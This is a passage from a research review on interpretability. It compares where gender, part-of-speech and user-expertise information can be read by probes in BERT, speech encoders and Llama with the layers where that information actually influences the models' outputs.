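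The layer where a property most affects word prediction can also differ from the layer where it is easiest to read. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT-base at a time. Word prediction changed only mildly up to layer 8 and suffered most at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best at lower layers. Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, but at layers 3 and 12 for masked words.

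None of these layer-by-layer tests covered gender. A useful test would remove gender information from each upper layer and measure how well BERT predicts hidden pronouns and other hidden words. If only the pronoun predictions got worse, BERT would mainly be using the information to restore gendered words. If predictions of words like "surgeon" or "nurse" also changed, it would be using gender more widely.

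### Whether upper layers restore gender after its removal

If the upper layers of an encoder need gender information, they might rebuild it after a researcher removes it from a lower layer. Elazar and colleagues saw a similar recovery for parts of speech. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. When they removed it from a higher layer, the probes fell 17 to 46 points short.

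Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, ran a similar test on two speech encoders, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. These models transcribe recordings, so the test concerned the speaker's gender. They used LEACE to remove gender from the vectors entering each layer, then probed that layer's output.

The early layers recovered gender almost completely. They could because the removal affects only information that a linear probe can detect, and a more complex probe still detected gender in the altered vectors. Recovery was weaker in higher layers, and the last two did not restore gender at all.

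The effect on transcription differed between the models. The table gives the percentage of wrong words on two collections of recordings.

| Recordings | Wav2Vec2 before | Wav2Vec2 after | HuBERT before | HuBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 | 19.23 | 21.57 |
| Librispeech | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.07 | 2.90 |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight. That is fair for Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on Librispeech. They didn't test whether removing a random direction would have a similar effect, so it is unclear whether HuBERT used gender information for the task or the intervention disturbed something else.

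Krishnan and colleagues also examined where in a recording gender information appeared. Before the models were fine-tuned to transcribe speech, a probe could detect gender at nearly every time step. Afterwards, in the last four layers, it could detect gender only near the beginning and end, where recordings are often silent. They suggest that fine-tuning removed gender information from the middle to make room for information about the words. This change barely affected a probe that used the average over the whole recording.

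The same could happen in a text encoder, where fine-tuning might remove gender from some tokens and leave it in others. But speech encoders are weak evidence about BERT's late rise, because gender is present throughout a person's speech but in only a few words of a biography. The speech encoders had also already been trained on their final task.

### Readable early, used late

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) found the biggest gap between the layers where an attribute can be read and the layers where the model uses it. It studied how Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger, text-generating model with 80 layers, represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. Its dataset, ExpertCollab, has 28 artificial conversations in which the model plays both partners, at levels from high-school student to professor. Neither partner states their level, so the model has to infer it from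 what the other writes.

A linear probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. By layer 40, it did little better than chance. To find where this information affects later layers, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations in which one participant had different levels of expertise. They added the difference between the two conversations' vectors at one layer and measured its effect on a probe at the last layer:

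E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

The three values of p are the last probe's confidence in the source conversation's level when given the altered, original and source vectors, respectively. An E of 1 means the change reached the last layer in full, and 0 means it had no effect. E was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward. A random change of the same size produced no comparable rise in E.

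The contrast is striking, but the method partly favours late layers. Adding the whole difference turns one conversation's vector at that position into the other's, including everything unrelated to expertise. More than 70 layers can still draw on the unaltered conversation to overwrite a change made at layer 8, but only a few can do so for a change at layer 72. The final probe is also applied to a layer where expertise is hardly detectable, so its confidence may partly reflect other differences between the conversations.

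*Inferred Author Gender as a Variable Affecting LLM Behaviour*, a University of Waterloo study of GPT-2, is closer to the subject. Its interventions, guided by a linear probe, suggest that the gender GPT-2 infers for an author influences the model's output. Neither result transfers directly to BERT, which reads whole texts and doesn't hold conversations. But if the separation in Llama is real, gender could still influence the output from a layer where it is hard to read, and BERT's low point may not be where gender matters least.
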